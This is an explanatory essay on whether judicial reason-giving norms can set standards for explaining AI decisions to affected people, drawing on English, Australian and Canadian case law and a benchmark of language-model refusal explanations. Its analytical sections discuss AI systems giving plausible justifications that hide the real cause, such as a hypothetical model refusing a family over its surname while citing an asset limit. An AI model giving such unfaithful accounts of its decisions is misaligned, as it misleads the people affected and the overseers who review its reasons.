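# Judicial reason-giving as a standard for explaining AI decisions to the people they affect

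## What judicial reasons are for, and how AI systems now make decisions about people

Judicial reason-giving is the practice in which judges offer grounds for a decision when they issue it. In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, where earlier judgments form part of the law, a judge usually tells the losing party why they lost, states the rule that governed the case, and either follows earlier decisions on the same point or explains why not. Computer systems are now used in decisions about credit, insurance, public benefits and housing. Few of these decisions resemble a trial, but the person a decision is about (the affected person) tends to want to know much the same things as a losing litigant.

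*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) recommends holding AI systems, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one humans already meet. Its group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists thought this was generally technically feasible, though sometimes onerous in practice. The standard for humans varies widely. The group points out that society expects little explanation from an experienced doctor and none from someone who loses their own money on an investment. Judges face one of the more demanding standards, and courts have worked out in some detail what a judge's reasons must contain.

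### The parts of a judgment

A common-law judgment typically has five parts: the facts, the issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates them with a dispute over trust property, which a trustee holds for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. The facts are that a trustee wrongfully transferred the property to a woman who paid nothing for it and knew nothing of the wrong, and the beneficiary now wants it back. The issue is a question of law, whether someone who innocently received trust property as a gift must return it. The beneficiary relies on the breach of trust and the lack of payment. The recipient relies on her good faith and on the trustee's legal power to pass the property on. In its reasoning, the court explains why the gift matters more than the trustee's power. Its ruling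 is that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying, must return it, and the result is that the beneficiary wins.

The ruling and the result are easy to confuse. The result concerns two people, while the ruling covers everyone who is ever in the recipient's position. A letter containing only the words "application refused" gives a result and none of the other four parts. Many judgments contain no new ruling, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened. The judge then has to decide whose account to accept.

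Courts in civil-law countries, where law rests mainly on legislative codes, also state reasons, but their reasons emphasize the code more than earlier cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers in some legal systems may cite past decisions to a court, but the court may justify its own decision only by legislation and similar materials.

### What the reasons are for

In the 1987 case *Soulemezis v Dudley Holdings*, Justice McHugh set out three purposes of judicial reasons. In *Adequate, Sufficient and Excessive Reasons*, a talk to the Judicial College of Victoria, the Australian appeal judge Weinberg (2014) found no better account. The first purpose is fairness to the parties, who can see from the reasons how far the judge understood and accepted their arguments. Reasons also constrain the judge's power by giving grounds that others can attack. Finally, because common-law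 courts make rules as well as settle disputes, reasons let lawyers, legislators and the public work out how a court will probably decide similar cases in future.

In a 1984 case that Weinberg also discusses, Justice Kirby listed further benefits of giving reasons. Reasons show the recipient whether the decision contains an error worth appealing. The prospect of public scrutiny discourages arbitrary decisions, and having to write reasons makes the decision-maker more careful and rational. Kirby wanted to extend the duty to give reasons from judges to government officials generally, but Australia's High Court reversed the ruling and left that step to legislatures.

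In the introduction to the National Judicial College of Australia's *Judicial Decisions* (2008), Murray Gleeson, then Chief Justice of Australia, tied a court's authority to the reasons it gives, calling explanation "an essential part of the justification of an exercise of judicial power". Juries give no reasons, but the public accepts what Gleeson called their "inscrutable verdict". He argued that a jury's authority comes instead from the integrity of the trial, the judge's instructions on the law, and the collective wisdom of a group drawn from the community.

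These are experienced judges' views of their own work, and nobody in this exchange measured anything. The claim about care in deciding is the most open to empirical testing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite research in which having to explain a decision had both good and bad effects on the decision. Weinberg retells an old story that also raises doubts about the claim. Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century English judge, is supposed to have advised a businessman new to the bench to give judgments, which would probably be right, but never reasons, which would almost certainly be wrong.

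The purposes also differ in what they require: guiding later cases takes a good public rule, while review for bias or irrelevant considerations depends on the truth about how the judge reached the decision. If a judge rules against a litigant out of dislike and then writes an impeccable judgment on other grounds, future litigants still get a clear and usable rule, but the appeal court cannot see the one fact that would have led it to overturn the decision.

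Writing reasons can make decisions more careful only if whoever decides also does the writing. In an AI system, separate programs often do these two jobs. The deciding system is the AI or rule system that produces the decision, and a second program may write the explanation afterward. That explanation may have other uses, but it cannot improve the decision, because the decision has already been made.

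### Three arrangements behind the phrase "AI decision"

People use the phrase "AI decision" for at least three arrangements, and "the reason for the decision" means something different in each.

In one of them, a statistical model turns data about a person into a score. SCHUFA, the best-known German credit bureau, rates consumers on a scale from 100 to 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria. Banks, telecommunications companies and retailers use the score to check whether someone is creditworthy. SCHUFA describes it as the first completely transparent score of its kind in the world. A bank also looks at other data, so the score contributes to a refusal but is not itself the decision.

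Someone whom a bank turns down after such a check and who asks for the reason might want to know which criteria lost them points, why those criteria carry the weight they do, or where the bank set its cut-off and why. Simple addition of points answers only the first question. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, quotes a consumer whose rating had fallen to merely "good" although, as far as the consumer could tell, nothing in their finances had worsened. The consumer called the drop neither transparent nor justified. A full table of points would make the drop transparent but would not justify it. German courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA must disclose about its scoring. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the Federal Court of Justice sent four such cases back for a new hearing in October 2026.

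Another design makes the decision with fixed rules and uses a language model only to put the result into words. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine the two technologies, gives the example of a clerk who asks whether the company can pay an invoice. The model passes the question to the rule system, receives the verdict, the decisive quotations and a list of missing evidence, and phrases them as a reply. A third program then checks that the reply uses the same decision word as the rule system. This check guards against a reply that turns a no into a yes, but it would not catch one that gives the wrong reason for the right verdict.

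Oscar, an American health insurer, runs something close to this. In *Building a Superagent*, the company's own account, Takácsi, Sahi and Shah describe an assistant that tells members whether their plan covers a procedure and what it will cost. For many questions, the assistant runs a simulated claim through the insurer's real claims system so that the answer matches what an actual claim would get. A language model then writes the reply with citations. Human auditors judged 96% of the replies in the last of four test batches to be completely factual, compared with 90% for Oscar's human staff on a comparison set. The assistant answers questions about benefits and does not issue refusals, but according to OpenAI, which supplies the underlying model, Oscar has also built a tool that answers doctors' questions about a claim from detailed logs of every decision made in processing it.

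"The reason" has its clearest meaning here, as the rule that applied and the facts that triggered it, which anyone with access to the rule system can look up. But the rule system is not fully separate from the language model. When a member asks about a procedure in everyday words, Oscar's language model works out which billing code the member probably means, and the claims system then prices that code. If the model picks the wrong code, the claims system correctly prices a procedure the member didn't ask about.

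In the remaining arrangement, the language model itself reaches the outcome, though current examples tend to keep a person involved. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private alternatives to court, offers an "AI arbitrator" that reads the case documents and drafts a recommended award with legal reasoning. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any needed revisions and issues the binding award. According to AAA-ICDR (the association and its international division), the service began with two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and its developers trained it on the association's past construction awards.

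Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that the Trump administration set up in 2025, cancelled humanities grants on a large scale. Two of them described under oath how they had used ChatGPT and keywords associated with diversity programmes to do it. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon, of a federal court in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful, as ABC News reported in *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). She held that the staff had no authority to make the decisions and had used race, gender and other protected characteristics as criteria. The staff defended the cuts as a way to reduce the federal deficit. A scholar who lost a grant could therefore take the reason to be the chatbot's output, the keyword, or the staff's aim.

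Even leaving aside the people involved, more than one thing could count as the reason for a language model's decision. The model can produce a self-explanation, which is its own account of why it gave an answer. Many models also write a reasoning trace, the text they generate while working towards the answer. A third candidate is the computation that produced the output, which neither text necessarily describes correctly. When a human arbitrator signs a model's draft, the reason could also be whatever persuaded the arbitrator to sign.

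### Justification, causal explanation and faithfulness

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) presents a benchmark, a set of constructed test cases, in which a rule system decides and a language model writes the explanation. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its income is low enough and it has no disqualifying history, but it has net assets above the federal limit of $100,000 and owns a home that is suitable to live in. Either fact alone bars admission under the federal rules, so the system refuses the application. The language model, given the rules and the application, wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation, but did not mention the home.

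A justification explains why a decision is right under the applicable rules and facts. By that measure the letter is complete, because the regulation bars families with assets over $100,000 and this family has more. A second ground would not make the refusal any more correct.

A causal explanation describes what actually produced the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues define explanation similarly, as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. They want it to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar-looking cases were decided differently. For the housing family, the main factors were the assets and the home, and the letter gives half of the answer.

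Their question about changing a factor is hard to answer when more than one factor is enough for a refusal. One way to answer it is a counterfactual test, which changes one or more facts of the case to see whether the decision changes. If the family's assets were under the limit, the system would still refuse them because of the home, and if there were no home, it would still refuse them because of the assets. It would accept them only if both facts changed. A tester who changed one fact at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

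An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names all the factors that produced the decision and no others. The housing letter is only partly faithful, because what it says about the decision is true but it omits a factor that mattered. Some existing measures are less strict. As Arunkumar V points out, the letter would get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether an explanation names a rule that really applied. But a family that relied on the letter, reduced its assets and applied again would be refused again, this time because of the home.

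Now suppose that a language model had read the same file and refused the family because of its surname, but the letter still cited the asset limit. The justification would be as good as before, since the limit and the assets have not changed, but the letter would be wholly unfaithful. A letter that cited the surname would be faithful but would not justify the refusal. A reader who had only the letter citing the asset limit could check the justification against the regulation but could not detect the surname's role.

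Scoring models raise the same difficulty. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that such contributions do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. If a scoring model had refused the housing family, a chart might attribute 40% of the result to their address, and the family could fairly reply that their address should not have counted at all. The same paper distinguishes other things an affected person may need to know, such as how to correct the outcome, who approved it, and why the standard is just. The $100,000 limit, for example, could be the right rule to apply and still be a bad rule. Whether an affected person can claim a justification, a causal explanation or both is disputed, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026)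 favors justification.

Some people who work on AI safety support borrowing from the courts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that legal institutions of reason-giving could serve as a blueprint for human oversight of AI systems that nobody fully understands. It argues that the public can rarely watch those who act on its behalf make decisions in real time, and that reasons partly make up for this. It also concedes that the technical methods for explaining AI outputs are often unreliable. However, the operator of an AI system can run the same case again with one fact changed, as many times as it likes, which no appeal court can do with a judge. The question is which norms for judges' reasons can become standards for explaining AI decisions, and how anyone could check that a particular explanation meets them.

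## Whether an affected person is owed a justification or a causal explanation

The family was refused housing because of its surname, but the letter it received cites the asset limit. The letter gives a sound justification but not a causal explanation. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the housing authority owes the family anything more. Some hold that people are entitled only to a good justification, whether a judge or a machine made the decision. Others hold that a justification unrelated to how the decision was made has little value and may do harm.

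### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favor of an act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, and he cannot be bothered to see his doctor. His wish to know explains the donation but does not justify it, because a doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

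Software has no motives in the ordinary sense. The closest thing it has to a motivating reason is the input or computation that produced its output, which tools such as LIME are meant to identify. When a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer for him. It then reports the simple model's weights, such as those on his income or debts, as the explanation. Another applicant would get different weights. The simple model is linear and the bank's is not, so it can match the bank's model for Steve but not for every applicant. Babic and colleagues call this kind of explanation a rationalization. They warn that people who later learn an explanation was unreliable will lose faith in the system that made the decision.

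They conclude that what matters to affected people is "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation". A justification gives only normative reasons, which people can work out by moral argument without seeing inside the model. They think people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which doctors recommend with confidence although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

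They also appeal to court practice. An American appeal judge reviewing a trial decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound, and sets aside any suspicion that the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, is too favorable to the police. Similarly, a judge's argument about whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act includes wetlands is equally persuasive whether or not the judge wants to protect wetlands.

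Two of Babic and colleagues' own examples weaken their conclusion. They concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court. A bribe is a motivating reason, so at least some causes of a decision count against it however good the written judgment is, and it is hard to see why a surname should not be one of them. Their other example is a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs, which lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it, but it also shows why a patient might want a causal explanation. A hospital could defend most places in the queue on medical grounds, and the car's effect would be discovered only if someone found out what the system responds to.

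### What a justification would contain

Advocates of justification use the word in different ways. Babic and colleagues want an ethical defense of the way a system distributes benefits and harms. They imagine a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. The first fifty are white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the other fifty are Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place. Someone might try if a coin toss had set the order, but they doubt that chance is an acceptable way to allocate organs in ordinary times. They would not leave such arguments to software, because the arguments require moral judgment.

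*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that explanations of credit scoring should be closer to a court judgment. It borrows a distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, in which they defend it to others. It places technical accounts of a credit model in the context of discovery and argues that a refused borrower should instead get the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument from these to the result. A Polish court that consults an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided the matter, and the paper holds a bank that buys a credit score from another company to the same standard.

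Some of its evidence comes from earlier research in which lawyers read passages of text with the parts that had most influenced an AI classification marked. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. This is a good reason not to send customers the raw output of technical tools, but it does not show that a cause stated in plain words would be useless to people.

The paper also suggests that a language model could in principle write the justification from the case data and the output of technical explanation tools. If the tools attributed the decision to a customer's surname, but the bank's lending criteria based it on the customer's debts, someone would have to decide which reason to put in the letter.

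In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) use "justification" to mean a description of the norms and values that guide the use of a system. They exclude text that a program generates to rationalize a single decision. They argue that people tend to see an automated decision as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, and so want to know why the institution considers the outcome right as well as how the system reached it. Their example is a system that Austria's employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. They drafted one information sheet with arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm a jobseeker, and another listing the ethical principles behind the system.

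A list of principles is only a promise, so Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets them in practice. They draw on a framework in which a good explanation consists of a norm and a record of whether the institution followed it. The record has to describe what the system did, so their proposal supplements causal information rather than replacing it.

In theory, the housing authority could show how the asset limit applies to the family's finances, explain the principles under which it uses AI, and argue that a limit of $100,000 is a fair way to share out scarce homes. An ordinary refusal letter has room for little more than the first of these.

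### One standard for officials and machines

Danish municipalities compensate parents for earnings they lose by staying home to care for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter on European administrative law, discusses "Parent A", whose claim a municipality refuses because the child's illness does not count as serious. An adequate explanation would name the illness and the statutory test and show how they connect, perhaps by comparing the illness with a list of qualifying diagnoses. Nobody expects the municipality to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain, and *What's in the Box?* concludes that it need not describe an algorithm's mathematics either, because neither description would link the decision to the law. On this view, human officials' existing duty to explain their decisions should apply unchanged to AI.

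*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* makes the same comparison with neurons. In both works it proves less than it seems to, because causes can also be described at a level between brain activity and the text of a statute. A caseworker might refuse Parent A because of the diagnosis, a foreign-sounding name, or a budget that has run out. People often ask about causes of this kind, and a caseworker can answer honestly in one sentence.

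Existing law may also require more than the comparison implies. According to the chapter, Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful, which it interprets as correctly stating the grounds that support the decision. A letter citing the asset limit might pass that test even if the model had responded to something else. But the chapter also quotes a European Union formula that calls for the considerations that "determined the decision", and a surname can determine a decision without supporting it. According to a footnote in the chapter, we can never know why even human officials reached a conclusion, only whether their explanation was accurate and sufficient under the law.

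One proposal for keeping standards up is an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's written answers can pass for a person's. An official and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who does not know which draft is which, bases the final decision on the more convincing one, and that decision is added to the data from which the system learns. This tests whether the system can write reasons as good as an official's. Because it compares only the texts, it cannot show whether those reasons had anything to do with how the system chose the outcome.

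Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect critics of AI of a double standard. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and argue that people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent.

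Hill disputes the second premise. He argues that human minds are opaque in ways that are stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change fast. His extreme example is that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do. He also argues that humans will go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill offers little evidence that human minds are so uniform, and people who have appeared before two different judges might doubt it. Still, predictability matters, because an institution can plan for a clerk who dislikes certain surnames but would hardly think to check for one who marks people down for driving a red car.

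Two simpler reasons support asking more of software than of human officials. Unlike a credit model, a caseworker has a claim to some privacy of thought. Causal explanations are also easier to get from a model, because its operator can rerun it on an altered file. An institution still uneasy about the different standards could ask more of its human officials.

### What a justification leaves out

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) examines what reasons achieve in law and whether explanations of AI output can achieve the same. It identifies four functions: improving decisions, helping people challenge them, respecting the autonomy of those involved, and supporting the decision-maker's authority. The first two also appear in Justice Kirby's list. Much of this depends on a human decision-maker feeling the pressure of having to explain, which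 a scoring model does not feel. A chart of feature weights gives a layperson little to use in an appeal, and the paper expresses doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.

Explanations do serve the remaining function, authority, and this worries them most because an explanation can lead people to trust a system that does not deserve it. They point to early tests of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, which gave coherent explanations even for nonsensical or wrong answers. In a longer treatment, *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) add that the law does not require juries to give reasons because deliberation and the need for unanimity already restrain them. If reasons are mainly a restraint on human judgment, it makes sense to look for restraints that work on machines. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they do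 not yet have an alternative.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' point about pressure holds for the model but less clearly for the people around it. A housing authority that has to publish the grounds of its refusals has a reputation to protect and can withdraw a bad model. They allow for some influence of this kind but expect it to be small. Their warning about trust applies to justifications at least as much as to charts. A refused family is more likely to believe a fluent letter that cites the right regulation than a diagram of weights, and a language model can write such a letter even when the decision had quite different causes.

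Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues on political grounds that a justification is not enough. People who govern others must use their power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have a right to that power. A "mere justification", Lazar's term for an account of why an act was permissible, covers only the ends. To judge the procedure and the right to decide, citizens need to know how the decision was made and by whom.

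Lazar imagines a town that has a computer secretly pick 100 special constables to deal with litter, and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a resident to pick something up, the resident cannot tell whether the constable is genuine. Lazar argues that the constables therefore have no authority, even though the town meant to grant it. Power that the public cannot check is likewise illegitimate, however wisely officials use it.

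On this view, officials owe explanations first to the political community, and to the affected person as one of its members. They must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen, on request, that proper rules and evidence led to the outcome, but they need not explain every decision as it happens or every technical detail. Lazar's example of what such explanations can reveal is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent thousands of demands for repayment of welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the algorithm averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

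Lazar also answers the paracetamol comparison. Patients can sensibly prefer a drug that works to one that doctors can explain, because trials measure whether it works and because doctors generally want what their patients want. Those conditions often don't hold when institutions use models to govern people. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a model predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done on release. Lazar responds to the objection that human motives are obscure too by arguing that an institution can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike, without anyone having to know an official's motives.

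### A correct refusal with the wrong cause

These positions differ most clearly in the case of the family with the unlucky surname. Suppose the family owns no home, so only its assets of $130,000 disqualify it. Suppose also that two counterfactual tests show that the model would admit the family with a different surname and the same assets, but refuse it with the same surname and assets of $80,000. The refusal is then correct only by luck. The letter states the law correctly but is useless as advice, because reducing its assets to $80,000 would not get the family admitted.

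The letter does well by the standard of *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. It contains the facts, the provision and the argument that connects them, and an official checking it would find nothing wrong. But it doesn't give the recipient knowledge they can act on, which is the paper's main goal for consumers.

*What's in the Box?* would have the authority write to the family as it would if a caseworker had decided. The paper's blind comparison would not reveal the fault in this case, because a competent official would also refuse the family and cite the same limit, so the senior official would see two drafts that agree. The fault would show up in other cases. If a family with the same surname but modest savings applied, the official would draft an acceptance and the model would draft a refusal.

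Babic and colleagues would tell the family about the limit and why it is fair. They would probably also condemn the model, because they accept that a society may rule out ethnicity as a factor whatever the consequences, and surnames often reveal ethnicity. But the right they propose would not entitle the family to know what the model responded to. Kolářová and Schmude would have the authority declare in advance that surnames play no part, and keep a record against which to check that claim. They use a similar example, an organization that says its algorithm is race-neutral, and think that people who receive a decision that looks racially biased should be able to trigger a review. But a single refusal that cites a real limit does not look biased, so this family would have little reason to ask for a review.

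Lazar would call the refusal "accidentally justified". In Lazar's view, someone who receives a decision that is correct in substance often has no valid complaint about it, though they may have lost a right to due process. The public has a clear complaint, because officials are using its power through a procedure it never approved. This view seems too hard on the family, who have two complaints that don't depend on a right to the home. The authority has treated like cases differently, since other families with $130,000 and a different surname are moving into public housing, and it has given this family false guidance about how to succeed next time.

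### Requiring both

The authority could owe the family a justification that is both sound and faithful. No letter can meet that duty here, because the factor that produced the refusal does not justify it. The duty therefore limits which decisions may stand, and the authority has to decide again with a process that considers the assets and ignores the name. The family will probably be refused again, but the new letter will accurately state what has to change.

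This answers the complaint that technical explanations confuse the people who receive them. "Your assets are above the limit" can be a fully faithful explanation without mentioning weights or formulas.

Babic and colleagues' doubt that anyone can discover the real causes is harder to answer. Rerunning the file shows whether the surname mattered, but only if a tester thinks to check it, and no list of tests can cover every possible factor like the red sports car. Claims of faithfulness will therefore be matters of degree, and the evidence for them may be poor. Where the evidence is too weak for a serious decision, the operator can switch to a model simple enough to read directly, which Babic and colleagues also favor when one is available. Some tasks, especially those involving text or images, may have no simple model that performs as well. An authority would then have to choose between accuracy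 and being able to vouch for the reasons in its letters. For decisions about who gets a home, Lazar's argument supports giving up some accuracy to be able to vouch for the reasons.

Even a letter that meets both conditions reaches only one household. The public's complaint is about a pattern across thousands of files, which nobody can see from a single refusal, so the authority would also need records that outsiders can examine. The family also cannot check its letter, so somebody with access to the deciding system has to do it.

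## Answering the person who loses

English judges must explain to the losing party why it lost. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, reported in 2000, the parties' expert witnesses contradicted each other. The trial judge wrote 29 pages but preferred the defendants' experts without explaining why, and the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial on that ground alone. Lord Justice Henry explained that the duty varies with the dispute. If two witnesses remember an event differently, it may be enough for the judge to say which one he believed, but if each side has put forward reasons and analysis, the judge must engage with them and explain the preference.

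The barrister Simon Hill (2026) collects the main passages from this line of cases in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* and treats *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002) as the leading authority. By 2002, *Flannery* had led to a great many appeals about inadequate reasons, and the Court of Appeal wanted to define the duty's limits. Judges must identify the issues that were vital to their conclusion and explain how they resolved them, but they need not answer every argument or list every factor that influenced them. A judge who has to choose between experts can simply explain that one was better qualified, or that one opinion fitted the other facts better.

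The court also discouraged losing parties from appealing on this ground if they could understand the decision given what they knew of the evidence and arguments at trial. That is reasonable for someone who sat through a trial. Someone refused by a computer usually has only the decision letter, so the letter has to explain more than a judgment would.

In *Simetra v Ikon* (2019), Lord Justice Males added four points of guidance. Judgments can be short, but they must be careful. A judge may leave points out, but must write enough to show that he has considered the evidence as a whole. The best way to show this is to set out the issues, the evidence on each, and the reasons for accepting or rejecting the most important evidence. If apparently compelling evidence points against the judge's conclusion, fairness requires him to explain why he does not accept it.

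### A ruling that did not answer the loser

In *GLAS SAS (London Branch) v European Topsoho SARL & Ors* (2025), the Court of Appeal considered a ruling that fell short of this standard. A Luxembourg company had defaulted on €250 million of bonds, and one of its managers then transferred valuable shares to another company, Dynamic, for €1. The bondholders' trustee sued to get the shares back. One judge allowed Dynamic to defend the claim only if it paid €9 million into court as security, and another ordered it to return the shares. Dynamic did not pay the money or return the shares. Xinbo, a Chinese partnership, then joined the case, claiming that Dynamic had been holding the shares on its behalf, but missed the deadline for filing its defence.

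After a hearing of about 70 minutes, a judge ruled that Xinbo could defend itself only if it got Dynamic to return the shares and paid €10 million into court. In brief oral reasons, he referred to the two earlier decisions and two paragraphs of the trustee's written argument, and said he was persuaded "notwithstanding all the points that I have heard in response". He found "an air of surreality" about Xinbo's position and wanted to protect the dignity of the court process. The €10 million struck him as a round figure.

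Lady Justice Falk, with whom the other two appeal judges agreed, held that these reasons were inadequate even when read with the transcript of the hearing. The judge had barely engaged with Xinbo's case. He had accepted that Xinbo had behaved less badly than Dynamic, but did not explain why Xinbo should pay more or meet an extra condition. She advised newer judges that explaining why they are rejecting the loser's case usually matters more than describing the attractions of the winner's. Accepting the winner's arguments "for the reasons they give" will usually not be enough. She thought that explaining why the loser's case failed would reduce appeals and help keep judges rigorous.

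She then answered Xinbo herself. Xinbo had argued that it was separate from Dynamic and might not be able to make Dynamic hand over the shares. Falk replied that Xinbo's whole defence was that Dynamic held the shares for it, so it could not also claim that it had no control over them. Xinbo had also argued that a six-week delay did not justify such heavy conditions. Falk agreed that the delay alone did not, but found that Xinbo had been running the litigation through Dynamic and so shared responsibility for Dynamic's much longer defaults. She added that rejecting Xinbo's objections did not by itself show that the conditions were appropriate, and explained their purpose and why they were proportionate.

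Xinbo still lost, and the original order stood. The first judge's result was acceptable, but he had failed in his duty to explain it. An AI system could likewise decide every case correctly and still fail to meet this norm, so its operator cannot show compliance by publishing accuracy figures.

### Responsiveness and the stakes

In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada applied similar principles to government officials. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who, unknown to him, were Russian spies. An official cancelled his certificate of citizenship, relying on an exception for the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. The court held that the official could not reasonably apply the exception to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges.

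More generally, the court required officials' reasons to "meaningfully account for the central issues and concerns raised by the parties". This requirement, called responsiveness, follows from the right to be heard, because officials show that they have listened mainly through their reasons. The court did not expect them to answer every argument, because that would paralyze public administration. But if an official fails to grapple with a central argument, a court may question whether they were paying attention.

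The court also required reasons to reflect what is at stake for the person. If a decision threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the official must explain why that decision best carries out the legislature's intention. An authority that automates its letters could sort decisions by their consequences and put more effort into explaining the loss of a home than the loss of a parking permit.

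This framework seems settled in Canada. *2025 developments in administrative law relevant to energy law and regulation* reports that relatively few speakers at a conference in summer 2025 raised concerns about it. Its practical reach is less certain. In *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*, Daly warns that courts never review many front-line decisions, and that it would be wrong to think *Vavilov* guides them. Routine front-line decisions are also the easiest to automate.

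### Four requirements for an AI explanation

The cases suggest requirements that someone could check in an AI system's explanation of a refusal:

1. The explanation names the affected person's strongest point. To check this, a reader who has not seen the explanation goes through the file and writes down the best case for the applicant, then compares the two.
2. It explains why that point did not prevail. If the same paragraph could go unchanged to an applicant who had made a different point, it does not answer this one.
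3. It deals with the evidence in the person's favor. The checker lists the documents that support the application and looks for an explanation of why they were not enough.
4. It gives every ground that would block the request on its own. Where fixed rules make the decision, a program can work out the full list.

The fourth requirement goes further than the English cases. A judge can often stop after finding one sufficient ground, and the losing party cannot normally bring the same case again. But a refused applicant can often reapply, and needs to know about every obstacle before doing so.

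The first two requirements assume that the person had a chance to make a point. Many application forms have boxes for income and address but no room for an argument. An operator that wants to answer applicants would first have to ask what they want to say.

### Why one true reason can fail

Arunkumar V studied the fourth requirement, using the public-housing refusal in which a language model's explanation included the family's assets but not its home. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. The applicant must still be asking for the same thing, so a student refused one kind of grant does not overcome the refusal by applying for another.

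Here, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and that the applicant could change without asking for something else. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C contains at least one fact from every reason for the refusal. If C contains no fact from one of the reasons, that reason still guarantees a refusal even after the applicant changes everything in C. If C does contain a fact from every reason, the facts outside C are not enough to guarantee a refusal, so some set of changes to the facts in C will lead to approval.

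The housing family faces two reasons for refusal, one based on its assets and the other on its home. The language model's explanation gave only the assets, and so didn't address the home. A single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. This holds in one set of rules, based on permissions for the code-sharing site GitHub. When a refusal under those rules has several reasons, they all involve the user's role, so any one of them includes something that can be changed to fix the problem.

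Arunkumar V turned seven sets of real rules into programs small enough to check every possible combination of facts. Four sets control access to computer systems, and three are US federal rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, when a refusal had more than one reason, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of cases. Under the housing rules, 2,292 combinations lead to refusal, 2,204 of them for more than one reason. These counts cover possible cases, so they do not show how often real applicants face several obstacles.

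Twenty language models then explained refusals from a set of 420 test cases, half with one reason for refusal and half with several. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the larger ones received only the cases with several reasons. In the standard version, each model received the rules, the request and the decision, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. The models produced 141,750 explanations across all versions. Another language model listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and the rule program calculated whether changing them could reverse the refusal. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

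On refusals with several reasons, the eleven small models gave recourse-valid explanations between 23% and 70% of the time. The range was 44% to 97% for four medium-sized models and 92% to 99% for five frontier models. Results worsened as the number of reasons grew, as these averages show:

| Reasons for the refusal | Small models | Small models asked to name every rule | Four models with reasoning turned up | Frontier models |
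|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

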